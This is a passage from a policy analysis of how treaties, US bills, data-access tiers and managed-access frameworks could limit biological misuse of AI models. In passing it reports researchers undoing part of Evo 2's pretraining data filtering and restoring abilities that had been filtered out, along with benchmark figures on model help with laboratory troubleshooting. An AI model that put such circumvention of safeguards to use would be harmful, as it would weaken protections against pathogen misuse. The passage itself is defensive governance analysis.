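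The argument about priorities is therefore persuasive for AI models but weaker for laboratories. Governments are already spending money on laboratories, and Wilmot James of Brown University says many of those built during the Covid-19 pandemic now need better security. Including security in a new building is usually cheaper than adding it later. The AHS Index recommends that every investment in infectious disease research or pandemic preparedness set aside money for biosafety, biosecurity and dual-use review. Funding for oversight would then grow with the work that makes it necessary, without taking money from cholera treatment.

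Funding is the harder problem. Foreign partners have supported much of Africa CDC's biosecurity work, and speakers at the launch of its new strategy said African countries must increasingly fund their own systems. If aid continues to fall before governments replace it, the countries now adapting the legal framework could have new laws but too few inspectors and trained reviewers to apply them.

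## The Pandemic Agreement and the Biological Weapons Convention

Two treaties bear on AI and biology in the United States, Europe and Africa, though neither regulates AI models. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, including any designed with AI, but it has no inspectors. The 2025 Pandemic Agreement would require countries to share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. It cannot take effect until negotiators finish an annex, which they hope to do by May 2027.

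### What the convention bans

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans member states from ever developing, making, stockpiling or otherwise obtaining biological agents or toxins of a kind, or in an amount, that peaceful uses cannot justify. It also bans weapons and equipment for delivering them. Fakti's *The New Danger* counts 189 members, which must destroy any stockpiles, and names Egypt, Syria and Israel among the countries that have not fully joined. The members include the United States, every EU member state and most African Union members.

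The Biological Weapons Convention's ban depends on purpose rather than a list of pathogens, and it applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production". It therefore covers viruses designed with AI as well as those found in nature. The bacteriophages that the Stanford and Arc Institute team made are lawful because their purpose is medical. A government that used similar software to make a weapon would break the treaty, even if nothing like that weapon existed when diplomats wrote the text in 1972.

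It is less clear when work on a computer becomes a violation. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits developing an agent as well as producing one, so a government that designed a weapon on a computer would arguably be in breach before it made anything. But the same files might belong to a vaccine programme, and another country would find it hard to prove their purpose.

The convention binds only states, but Article IV requires each member to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its own territory, including by companies and terrorist groups. The United States does this through a criminal statute that allows a life sentence, and South Africa through its 1993 act on weapons of mass destruction. In 2004, Security Council resolution 1540 placed a similar duty on all members of the United Nations, including those outside the convention. A government could cite these duties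 in support of a law on dangerous AI models, but neither specifically requires governments to make developers test a model or keep its weights private.

Countries could use Article X to argue against some restrictions. It gives members the right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes. Developing countries have long complained that export controls on biological equipment go against this promise. They could make the same complaint about a biological AI model that only American and European laboratories were allowed to use.

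### Why the convention has no inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent organisation whose inspectors visit factories. Biology is harder to inspect, because the tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a laboratory can quickly rebuild a large stock from a small sample. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add a system of declarations and visits in the late 1990s. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that visits could expose company and defence secrets without catching a country determined to cheat. AI makes inspection somewhat harder, because a programme to design a weapon needs only computers until someone decides to build it.

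A member of the convention that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. In 2022, Russia became the first country to use this procedure when it accused the United States of supporting a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The Council voted down its request for an inquiry. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged attack, but not to make routine checks of laboratories.

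In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith (2026) writes that past violations of the Biological Weapons Convention have gone unpunished and that the convention is seriously short of resources. He also thinks it reflects an outdated picture in which states develop weapons through complex supply chains, whereas open-weight models could help individuals develop them. His criticism of enforcement is stronger than his criticism of the focus on states, because Article IV already requires governments to deal with individuals, and the laboratory evidence does not show that a model can take a beginner all the way to a weapon.

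In December 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with compliance and verification on its agenda. Its most developed proposals were for two permanent bodies. One would match countries that need help with peaceful biology to countries that can provide it. The other would review advances in science and technology, and could advise governments on biological AI models much as the Advisory Group in the EU's proposed Biotech Act would. The members failed to agree on either body in December 2024. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block a plan that all the others support. The group's detailed proposals have not led to any new legal duties.

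### The American proposal for AI-assisted verification

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention that "everyone can trust". *The Invisible Inspectors*, an essay supporting the idea in the commentator newsletter Malone News, reports that the State Department has since described specific uses at meetings in Geneva.

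The essay describes six kinds of monitoring that such a system could combine. Software would search public DNA databases for signs of genetic engineering, and papers, patents and funding records for research that seems to be leading to a weapon. It would also look for suspicious patterns in orders for DNA and equipment, and in financial transactions. Sensors at important sites would test air and water, and epidemic models would help distinguish a natural outbreak from a deliberate one.

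Some of this could help analysts, who cannot read every paper or purchase record. But a secret programme would not publish its papers or upload its sequences, and suppliers need not screen or record many private orders for DNA in the United States. False alarms are another difficulty. If software examined 100,000 legitimate research projects and wrongly flagged 1% of them, investigators would have 1,000 false leads to follow, perhaps in search of one real programme, and they would still have to establish its purpose.

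The essay tests the idea on the origin of the virus that causes Covid-19, with a focus on the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Governments still disagree on this after years of investigation, and China would be unlikely to accept the verdict of an American AI system. Members would trust the results only if experts from several countries could check the data and the method. Members would also need to agree beforehand on what happens after an alarm, a problem they failed to solve in 2001.

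No agreed system had become public by early December 2026. Goldsmith, writing after a March workshop, still counted the lack of verification among the convention's main defects. Goldsmith expects the American initiative to feature prominently at the next review conference, which members have agreed to hold no later than 2027.

### Pathogen samples in exchange for vaccines

The Pandemic Agreement deals with outbreaks of any origin. Its most disputed part is based on access and benefit-sharing, the principle that those who supply pathogen samples or sequence data should share in the vaccines, medicines and other benefits that result. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 bird flu samples to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO), objecting that companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 WHO's members agreed on an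 influenza framework under which vaccine makers that receive samples commit to giving something in return.

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025, would extend this kind of exchange to other pathogens. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article in a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, summarises Article 12. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests. It would donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices. Contracts with WHO would make these promises binding.

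An annex has to supply the details, including who counts as a participating manufacturer. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) describes the annex's purpose as the rapid sharing of pathogens and their sequence data, and rapid and equitable access to the resulting products. The agreement does not yet bind any country, because countries cannot sign or ratify it until the annex is ready (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026).

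Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026. Their ninth meeting ended on 13 November without a final text but with progress on benefit-sharing and the roles of laboratories, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). They will meet three more times between January and March 2027, before the World Health Assembly in May.

Even the meaning of "pathogen with pandemic potential" is unsettled. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an article for the advocacy group Third World Network, describes the negotiators' September draft definition. It covered any pathogen that could spread continuously among people and cause a pandemic emergency. Negotiators had yet to decide whether to add a list of examples and whether to exclude influenza, which has its own framework. Because the draft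 defines a pathogen by what it can do, not where it came from, it would probably cover an AI-designed virus that someone had released, but it is less likely to cover a genome that exists only as a computer file.

### The African, European and American positions

The sharpest dispute is over whether users may access pathogen sequences anonymously. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want to allow this. Developing countries reply that nobody can hold a company to its promises without knowing that it used the data, so they would be sharing their sequences with no guarantee of getting the vaccines.

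The African countries negotiate as a group and have been among the firmest supporters of registered users and enforceable contracts. They also want benefits such as technology and training, which would help them before a pandemic begins. The European Union has defended open databases, arguing that scientists need data immediately and that heavy conditions could discourage manufacturers from participating. Both positions are reasonable, since openness speeds up research, and African countries waited for vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic while richer countries bought most of the early supply.

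The United States is not taking part in the Pandemic Agreement. President Trump ended American participation in the talks in January 2025, and Rebel News reports that the country's withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026. The administration has instead sought access to samples and data through bilateral health agreements with African governments. An American manufacturer could perhaps still sign a contract with WHO, but the US government would have no duty under the agreement to help carry out that contract. Because the United States has so many vaccine companies, its absence makes the promised 20% worth less to everyone else.

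### A new virus under two rules

Suppose a public laboratory in Ghana finds a new virus spreading between people. In this example, Ghana has ratified the Pandemic Agreement, and the finished annex requires the laboratory to upload the genome quickly to a recognised database. Ghana has also adopted a rule that only vetted users may see data on high-risk viruses, similar to the strict tiers of the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels.

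If the database follows the rule on checked users, a large European vaccine company may get the genome the same day, because it has already been checked. A hospital laboratory in Togo that wants to make a diagnostic test might wait ten days for approval. If cases double every five days, there will be four times as many by then. Waiting for a genome would also delay vaccines. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome.

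If the database releases the genome openly, the hospital can start work at once, but anyone can also add it to an AI model's training data. The team that undid part of Evo 2's data filtering used data on 110 viruses that infect people, as Chan and colleagues report. Once people had copied the genome, the database could not recall it. Ghana would have to break either its treaty obligation or its own rule, and international law does not accept a national law as an excuse for breaking a treaty.

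The drafters could avoid much of this conflict. Registration would help with both aims, because a record of who downloaded a sequence shows who owes benefits and gives investigators a starting point if someone misuses the sequence. The African group's demand is therefore partly a biosecurity measure, though its supporters want it mainly for other reasons. A database could register most users within minutes and check them more thoroughly later. It could also approve public health laboratories before an outbreak, provided that African institutions helped decide which ones qualified.

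Another option is to set different rules for different kinds of data. A laboratory developing a diagnostic test needs the genome but seldom needs detailed experimental results on how changes to the virus affect its behaviour. The annex could require rapid release of the genome and let databases restrict the experimental results to vetted users.

The annex should also say what happens when the rules still conflict. It could treat a security check as compatible with the duty to share if the database finishes the check within a day and applies the same standard to every country. If a virus is already causing an emergency, the restriction on its genome could lapse, because delay does immediate harm and secrecy would add little protection. The case for restriction is stronger for a virus that no longer circulates, because no patient is waiting for a test.

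The negotiators could write such rules. Ramakrishnan reports that they asked WHO's staff for papers on a coordinated laboratory network and on the sequence databases that the system might recognise. The conditions for recognising a database could include user registration and a deadline for approving requests.

### WHO's guidance and the International AI Safety Report

WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) gives governments, scientists, research institutions, funders and publishers principles and practical tools for managing three kinds of risk: accidents, theft or misuse of laboratory materials, and research that could be misused (dual-use research). Governments can adapt the framework to their own laws and resources, so it could be useful in African countries that have no system for reviewing dual-use research.

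The guidance is voluntary, and WHO published it about two months before ChatGPT appeared. Its general advice to consider risks throughout a project applies well to biological AI models, but it does not specify which capabilities developers should test for or when they should withhold a model's weights.

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 gives governments a shared account of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led the international group of experts who wrote it. They found that AI systems could provide detailed information relevant to biological weapons, including expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models after testing because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The experts also found it hard to judge how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials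 and doing the laboratory work, still hinder attackers.

The research that Chan and colleagues review shows why developers became more cautious. An early OpenAI study with 100 participants found that access to GPT-4 gave at most a mild benefit over the internet alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a language model. Later, on a test of specialised laboratory troubleshooting, the leading model answered 43.8% of questions correctly, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas. However, answering questions is easier than carrying out an experiment, and developers' inability to rule out a danger does not prove that it exists.

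The experts' report does not recommend particular policies, and no government has to act on it. Its findings support precautions for the most capable models but do not settle how burdensome those precautions should be.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, and both have developers of powerful AI models. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first talks on the risks of AI, and they discussed AI safeguards again at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported plans for a protocol on best practices to stop non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Such a protocol could cover a terrorist seeking help with a pathogen, but the announcement did not mention biology.

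In September the two governments agreed to establish an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists biological weapons among the risks that concern both countries, but the official wording it quotes refers only to the "risks and benefits" of AI. According to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more specific agenda in November: testing advanced models before release, keeping humans in control and reporting serious incidents.

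After that month's meeting, President Trump announced that he and President Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be. Bessent also said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

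The dialogue therefore does not mention biology, though the item on testing models before release could easily include it. Unofficial talks have gone further. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in a non-governmental US–China dialogue on AI and national security, discusses biological risks from AI as a concern the two countries share. The incident channel might also help in a biological emergency, but an investor quoted by The Straits Times points out that its value depends on how the text defines an "incident" and who answers at each end.

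Goldsmith argues that both countries have an interest in controlling how bioterrorists could use open-weight models, because the danger extends beyond the country that released the model. He recommends common standards for screening work on dangerous agents and some exchange of intelligence, even between rivals. A treaty is much less likely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that he saw little prospect of arms control for AI in the foreseeable future, and VOA reports that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

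Joint work on model testing is more realistic. American testers can examine a Chinese open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 once it is public, but by then its developer can no longer withdraw it. If both governments encouraged similar tests for biological risks before release, each would have some protection against the other's mistakes. They could start by comparing how they test safeguards, without exchanging full results or the answers those safeguards are meant to block.

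## Biosecurity Data Levels: limiting the data used for training

A biological AI model's abilities depend largely on its training data. A government could therefore limit some dangerous abilities by controlling access to certain data, even if it had no power over the model's developer. In February 2026, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and other institutions proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) for this purpose. The levels would leave most biological data open and set stricter checks for data that could help someone design a more dangerous virus. They have no legal force, and the main bills in Congress on biological data have other aims.

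### How much the data matters

Leaving out virus data made ESM3-open worse at viral tasks, and *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports a similar effect for Evo 2. But Evo 2 has no unfiltered version for comparison, so nobody knows how well it would have done without the filtering.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere, compares protein models of five sizes from one family, some trained on a large protein database and others on the same database without viral proteins. Leaving out the viral proteins made the larger models worse at all three kinds of viral task in the study but had little effect on their performance on tasks involving other proteins.

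The gap widened as the models grew. The largest models trained on the full database were much better than the smallest at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. With the same increase in size, the filtered models improved only about 36% as much, though the true figure could be from 13% to 60%. On non-viral proteins, they improved 99% as much. When the team left out only some viruses, the models got worse mainly at those viruses. This suggests that a model does not easily learn about one virus family from data on another, which is encouraging for anyone who wants narrow restrictions.

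Maiwald and colleagues tested only one type of model and trained each version once. Most of the loss in predictive ability came from a single virus family, and performance on some others hardly changed. The tests measured predictions about viral proteins, and no benchmark yet shows how such predictions relate to a person's ability to cause harm. The team found that someone who has the missing data can restore the lost ability at modest cost, so they suggest also controlling access to the data or the models.

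The kind of data may matter as much as the amount. Sequence data records the letters of a genome or protein, whereas functional data records what a virus does, such as how well a variant resists antibodies. Pannu and colleagues consider the shortage of functional data a current barrier to more capable models. Laboratories have to produce functional data through experiments, so it is much scarcer than sequence data, and restricting new results could make a real difference.

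### The five levels

In a 2026 *Science* article, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues urged governments, research funders and other organisations to restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), gives more detail on the Biosecurity Data Levels and how to run them.

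| Level | Example of the data | Check on the user | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The genome of a crop plant | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Genomes of viruses that infect people, animals or plants | Managed access | Access logs, download limits, a record of the user's stated purpose |
| BDL-2 | Results on which animal species a virus can infect | Accredited identity | Hardware security keys, hidden marks that help trace a leak |
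| BDL-3 | Results on how well a human virus spreads or resists treatment | Approval of the particular use | Work inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Results on variants that spread better or cause worse disease than the natural virus | Screening in advance | Stronger identity checks, such as facial recognition |

Each level keeps the safeguards of the level below and adds its own. The companion paper names the checks on users but leaves much of their detail to later rules. It does not explain, for example, how screening in advance at BDL-4 would differ from approving a particular use at BDL-3.

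A data level depends on what an AI model could learn from the data, whereas a laboratory biosafety level depends on how a pathogen could harm the people working with it. The two scales therefore do not correspond, despite their similar names. For example, the genome of a virus that scientists may handle only in a top-containment laboratory could be BDL-1.

The examples all concern viruses, and everything not on the list falls into BDL-0. Data on dangerous bacteria would therefore be open under the current draft, though Bloomfield and colleagues call their examples preliminary.

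The vague definitions are a bigger problem. The companion paper criticises older research rules for relying on what scientists "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment, but its own definitions of the levels use the same phrase. It proposes that experts turn the definitions into objective rules specifying the virus families, types of data and quantities that belong in each level, so much of the difficult work is still to be done.

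The proposal also has less formal support than some reports suggest. More than 100 researchers endorsed an appeal for controls on access to data, which followed a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that they had endorsed the framework itself, but the five levels are a later attempt to design those controls.

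### Who would classify the data

Suppose a university laboratory plans to measure how mutations help a respiratory virus escape antibodies. Under the proposal, the lead researcher would choose a level before collecting any data, ideally with a simple online tool. The data would probably be classed as BDL-3. A university or regional committee would then review the choice by a fixed deadline.

A new Pathogen Data Board would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments itself. Congress would create it as an independent body of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Bloomfield and colleagues want it to be independent because NIH, which has run many earlier oversight systems, also funds much of the research. However, the researcher and perhaps the researcher's university would make the first two decisions. The Board would need to check a sample of those decisions to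 find out whether laboratories were choosing levels too low.

A researcher who thought the level was too high could appeal to an independent body. This part of the proposal responds to experience with human genetic data, where NIH committees can take months to decide who gets access. Scientists have complained that some of those decisions seem arbitrary, and appealing them is difficult or impossible. The companion paper proposes giving researchers a guaranteed deadline and a right of appeal, both for classification and for requests to use data.

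The rules would bind private companies as well as government-funded laboratories, but only for newly created data, because nobody can take back data that others have already copied. The framework would therefore have little effect at first, but more as laboratories produced larger and better datasets.

If Congress did not act, NIH could make a first version of the rules a condition of its grants, an option that Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discuss in a *Scaling Laws* podcast episode. This would be quicker than legislation, but like the screening policy for synthetic DNA, it would leave out privately funded laboratories. NIH would also be policing research that it funds.

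### Secure research environments

If a vaccine company wanted to train a model on the university's results, it would have to apply to use them for a stated purpose, sign an agreement and work inside a secure research environment, a computer system where approved users run their own software on the data. Users can see the output of their analysis but cannot download the raw records.

The companion paper calls these "trusted research environments". Health researchers already use them. OpenSAFELY lets scientists in England analyse patient records without receiving copies, and the United States built a similar system for Covid-19 patients' records. For pathogen data, the system would block incoming internet traffic and the export of weights from models trained on highly hazardous data. Staff would check results for dangerous sequences or instructions as well as for private information.

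That last rule would prevent the company from releasing a dangerous model with open weights, but it might also discourage the company from taking part. A firm that had spent millions on a model would have to leave it on someone else's computers and trust the operator to protect it. Existing environments are also mainly for statistical work, not large AI training runs. Some of the proposed safeguards are immature. For example, the companion paper says hiding sensitive data from researchers while they work on it may be very difficult or impossible.

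Secure environments for AI would be expensive because they need a great deal of computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay to build a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply, with user fees helping to cover its running costs. American national laboratories such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore might host it. *AI and the Future of Medical Countermeasures to Protect Against Biological Threats* argues that these laboratories could train models on sensitive pathogen data because they already have powerful computers and secure facilities.

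### American rules and bills on biological data

American research funders mostly want scientists to share their data. Since 2023, NIH has required grant applicants to explain how they will manage and share their data. A laboratory that puts new virus measurements on a public website may therefore be doing what its funder asked.

The U.S. Senate's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (S. 4069), which Senators Todd Young and Ben Ray Luján introduced on 12 March 2026, would go further. It would give NIST two years to define when biological data is ready for training AI and to write standards for producing it. Agencies would then require qualifying research projects to meet the standards and would have to fund the extra work. NIST would also publish an inventory of existing datasets and set up a public database for the new ones.

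The bill requires cybersecurity frameworks, but it has no levels for pathogen data and no checks on users. It could make sensitive data easier to find. NIST could decide that a dataset is not "AI-ready", which might keep it out of the database, but the bill does not list danger as a reason to do so. Congress could fix this by requiring a biosecurity review before an agency publishes a dataset.

Another bill would create a single entry point for the country's biological data. According to a summary by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), the Energy Department would choose a national laboratory to run it, at a cost of $340 million over the first three years and $80 million a year after that. The commission, which Congress set up to advise it, is mainly concerned about competition with China, which it accuses of collecting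 American data while closing off its own. Outside assessors would check that the system managed access properly, but the summary does not propose separate treatment for dangerous viruses.

*Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026), a policy memo for EBRC, also starts from the problem that American data is scattered and hard to combine. Judd proposes a managed access framework as part of the answer. This suggests that people who want more useful data and people who want safer data could support the same infrastructure.

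Two bills from September 2026 would treat biotechnology as critical infrastructure, the legal category that includes power grids and water systems. One, H.R. 10568 in the House and S. 5522 in the Senate, covers genetic data systems that hold "genomic sequences and other sensitive biometric data". The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would oversee their security and train federal staff to protect them. The other, H.R. 10569 and S. 5502, would give the Department of Homeland Security 45 days to plan how to protect biotechnology companies and factories, according to Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

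These two bills are meant to keep out thieves and saboteurs, and would not stop a database from giving dangerous virus data to anyone who asked. The word "biometric" also suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly of human data.

These bills face the same 3 January deadline as other pending legislation. NSCEB (2026) notes that its legal authority expires three days earlier, so other supporters would have to promote the bills in the next Congress.

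### Privacy, rivalry and pathogen design

Limits on foreign access to data are stricter than the bills but serve a different purpose. A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 prohibits or restricts deals that would give China, Russia and certain other countries access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data. For human genomes, the rule applies to data on more than 100 people. It does not count pathogen data in the same dataset. NIH also barred institutions in these countries from using its controlled databases, which mainly hold human genetic and health data.

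Another law requires the director of national intelligence to help other agencies review deals in which certain foreign entities try to buy private organisations that hold biological data, according to the website PolicyRisk. The law specifically mentions attempts by the Chinese government to obtain such data.

Unlike under the BDL proposal, a database could comply with all of these rules and still offer everyone, including anonymous users, measurements of how a virus escapes immunity. The limits on foreign access would not stop a user in the United States from downloading the measurements, and privacy law does not cover measurements of a virus.

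The July 2026 research policy and the export controls are the American rules that come closest to controlling pathogen design. Both can limit what researchers share, but neither requires database operators to check their users.

European data law also mainly covers data about people. The General Data Protection Regulation gives genetic data special protection, but only if it relates to an identifiable person. The European Health Data Space Regulation will require researchers to use secure environments for much of their work with patient records, a legal model the EU could adapt to pathogen data. African data protection laws have the same focus, though some African countries also control access to their genetic resources under the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty meant to give countries a fair share of the benefits from the use of those resources.

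### Would the controls have slowed the response to Covid-19?

The Covid-19 pandemic is a hard test of the proposal because scientists needed data on the virus before they knew how far it would spread. Researchers shared the first genome openly on 10 January 2020. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, argues that the proposal might have restricted much of the research that followed.

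The genome itself would have been BDL-1, so a user might have needed an account and the database would have logged the download. These steps need not take long. Laboratories later shared millions of genomes of the virus through GISAID, which requires users to register and accept its conditions. But a week's wait for permission would have mattered a great deal, because Moderna needed only two days to settle on its vaccine design.

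Laboratory results on how the virus entered human cells and escaped antibodies could have been BDL-3 or BDL-4. Scientists around the world began producing such results within weeks, and many shared them before formal publication. Under the proposal, other teams would have had to apply for access to the results and use them inside a secure environment.

Bloomfield and colleagues anticipate this problem and would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a "significant and ongoing disease outbreak". But it can be difficult to decide when an outbreak meets that description. For COVID-19, if officials had waited until WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, the restrictions would have lasted 20 days after the genome's release. Waiting until WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March would have extended that to 61 days. The shorter delay would have affected few laboratory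 results, because scientists had produced little by then, but the longer one would have affected much of the early research.

The exception might also be too narrow. In 2020, vaccine designers relied on years of work on related coronaviruses that were not causing the outbreak. If the levels had existed since 2010, some of that work would have been kept in secure environments. Companies that already had approval could have continued, but a laboratory new to coronaviruses would have had to apply for approval during the emergency.

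The controls probably would not have delayed the first vaccine designs if registration had been immediate, but they could well have slowed other teams over the next two months. The blog post recommends an exception that does not require committees to deliberate during an outbreak. A better rule would lift the restrictions automatically once health authorities confirmed sustained spread between people, and would also cover close relatives of the virus.

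Once the data is public, officials cannot restrict it again after the outbreak, so the exception would permanently release data on viruses known to be capable of causing a pandemic. Even so, releasing the data is justified while an outbreak is killing people.

### Objections to restricting data

Many scientists object that open data is the basis of modern biology. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* notes that WHO regards sharing pathogen genomes as crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) warns that restricting large amounts of training data is impractical and more likely to hinder research.

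Supporters reply that they want to restrict only a small part of the data. In the database that Maiwald and colleagues used, proteins from viruses that infect people made up about 0.11% of entries, and all viral proteins together with their close relatives made up about 4.8%. Most biologists would therefore notice little change, but virologists and public health laboratories would face restrictions on much of the new data they use every day.

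The objection is strongest for BDL-1. Genomes are essential for tracking outbreaks, and public databases already hold a vast number of them, so restricting new ones would often do more harm than good. The objection is weaker for BDL-3 and BDL-4, where the data is scarcer, more expensive to produce and more closely linked to dangerous traits.

Another common objection is that restrictions come too late because so much pathogen data is already public. Axios quotes Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, as saying that legitimate researchers should have access but that scientists should not post such data where "no one can track who downloads it". Her point holds for future results, especially for newly discovered viruses and properties that nobody has yet measured, but an attacker could often use data that is already available on well-studied viruses.

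Some experts doubt that leaving pathogen data out of training does much to prevent dangerous abilities, because design methods often draw on unrelated or widely available data. The Stanford and Arc Institute team, for instance, designed working bacteriophages without detailed functional data. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if models could learn enough from sequences alone. Maiwald and colleagues' results suggest that the protein models they tested did not learn enough this way, but different or larger models might.

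Data controls also depend on new data being hard to produce. Pannu and colleagues note that automated laboratories, including some that researchers can hire remotely, are doing a growing share of laboratory work. If experiments become much cheaper, more people could produce their own data and avoid the restrictions. A rule in one country would also fail if laboratories elsewhere published similar results. The podcast discussion suggests that the United States could make a large difference by itself for now, since American laboratories produce most of the higher-level data.

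The proposal could make some models more open, because developers can release open-weight models with less concern if the data needed to make them dangerous is hard to obtain. It would also give developers clearer guidance on which virus data to leave out. According to Pannu, they now have to make their own best guess.

The most practical first step would be to restrict only new functional data in BDL-3 and BDL-4 and leave genomes open. NIH could try this with the laboratories it funds while researchers measure how much each type of data adds to a model's abilities. The trial would need a secure research environment, which the planned national data system could provide if Congress added user checks to the bill.

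## Managed access: deciding who may use a biological AI tool

Data controls don't affect models that are already trained, so the main option for those models is to control who may use them. None of the governments covered here has a general rule on this, so developers can normally let anyone use a biological AI model. The AI Act even reduces the paperwork for some general-purpose models if they are open source. The existing access norms come from research funders, non-profit institutes and companies.

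The US government has intervened over at least one model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, export controls temporarily affected Mythos 5, a general-purpose model with strong hacking and biology skills. Anthropic restored access for some American organisations after the government approved this. The decision did not set a rule for universities, which build most biological tools.

### How the NTI framework sets access

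In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for NTI, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose a voluntary system that matches access to the danger a tool poses. They drew on six interviews about existing access systems, 15 more with experts, and a workshop in September 2025.

The developer first gives the tool a risk level from 1 (very low) to 4 (high). Ideally, biosecurity specialists who know how weapons programmes work and where they tend to fail would help. Few academic groups have such specialists, so Carter and Butchello offer a simpler method. For eight types of tool, they list misuse scenarios adapted from work by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The developer considers how much its tool could help someone carry out any of these scenarios.

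The use of new experimental data can then raise a tool's level, because it can give a model abilities that nobody could get from public data. A tool may also belong at a higher level if it produces working designs very unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many kinds of organism.

Under the framework, access depends on the risk level and on what the user would receive. The developer has little control over a full model (code, training data and weights) once a user downloads it. With an application programming interface (API), users send requests to a model that stays on the host's servers, and the host can watch for odd patterns and refuse requests. The framework therefore sets looser conditions for API use.

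| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | A general model of proteins or genomes, not validated in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that avoid existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
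| 4 (high) | A model of high-risk pathogens, validated with new experimental data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Judging by these examples, ESM3-open and Evo 2 would probably be level 2 or higher, yet anyone can download them. The framework would therefore change how developers release some of the field's best-known models, as well as a few specialised virus tools, but only for future versions.

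Licences would support the checks. A level 2 licence would allow sharing only with other legitimate users, and a licence for level 3 or 4 would forbid any sharing. Standard licences of this kind do not yet exist. Even a good licence would only give the developer grounds to sue someone who leaked the weights.

A larger weakness is that developers rate their own tools. A research group that wants citations and has no staff to vet users has good reason to choose level 1, and no outside body would check its rating.

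### Two applicants for the same tool

Suppose a university group has used its own new laboratory results to build a model that predicts which changes would help a respiratory virus escape antibodies. The group rates the model level 4. Two people ask to use it: a virologist at another university and a former academic who now writes free outbreak-tracking software from home.

To use a biological AI tool through its API, each applicant must be identifiable and legitimate and have a reason for access. A virologist, for example, can show this by writing from a university address, presenting identification on a video call and pointing to her published papers. She also completes a training module on preventing misuse if one is available. These steps should not take her long.

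The software writer has no institutional address, but Carter and Butchello would also accept membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation, and he could use his old papers to show that he belongs to the scientific community. A human reviewer might well approve his request, whereas an automated form that accepted only university addresses would reject it. One of the experts interviewed for the framework wanted human reviewers instead of purely automated checks.

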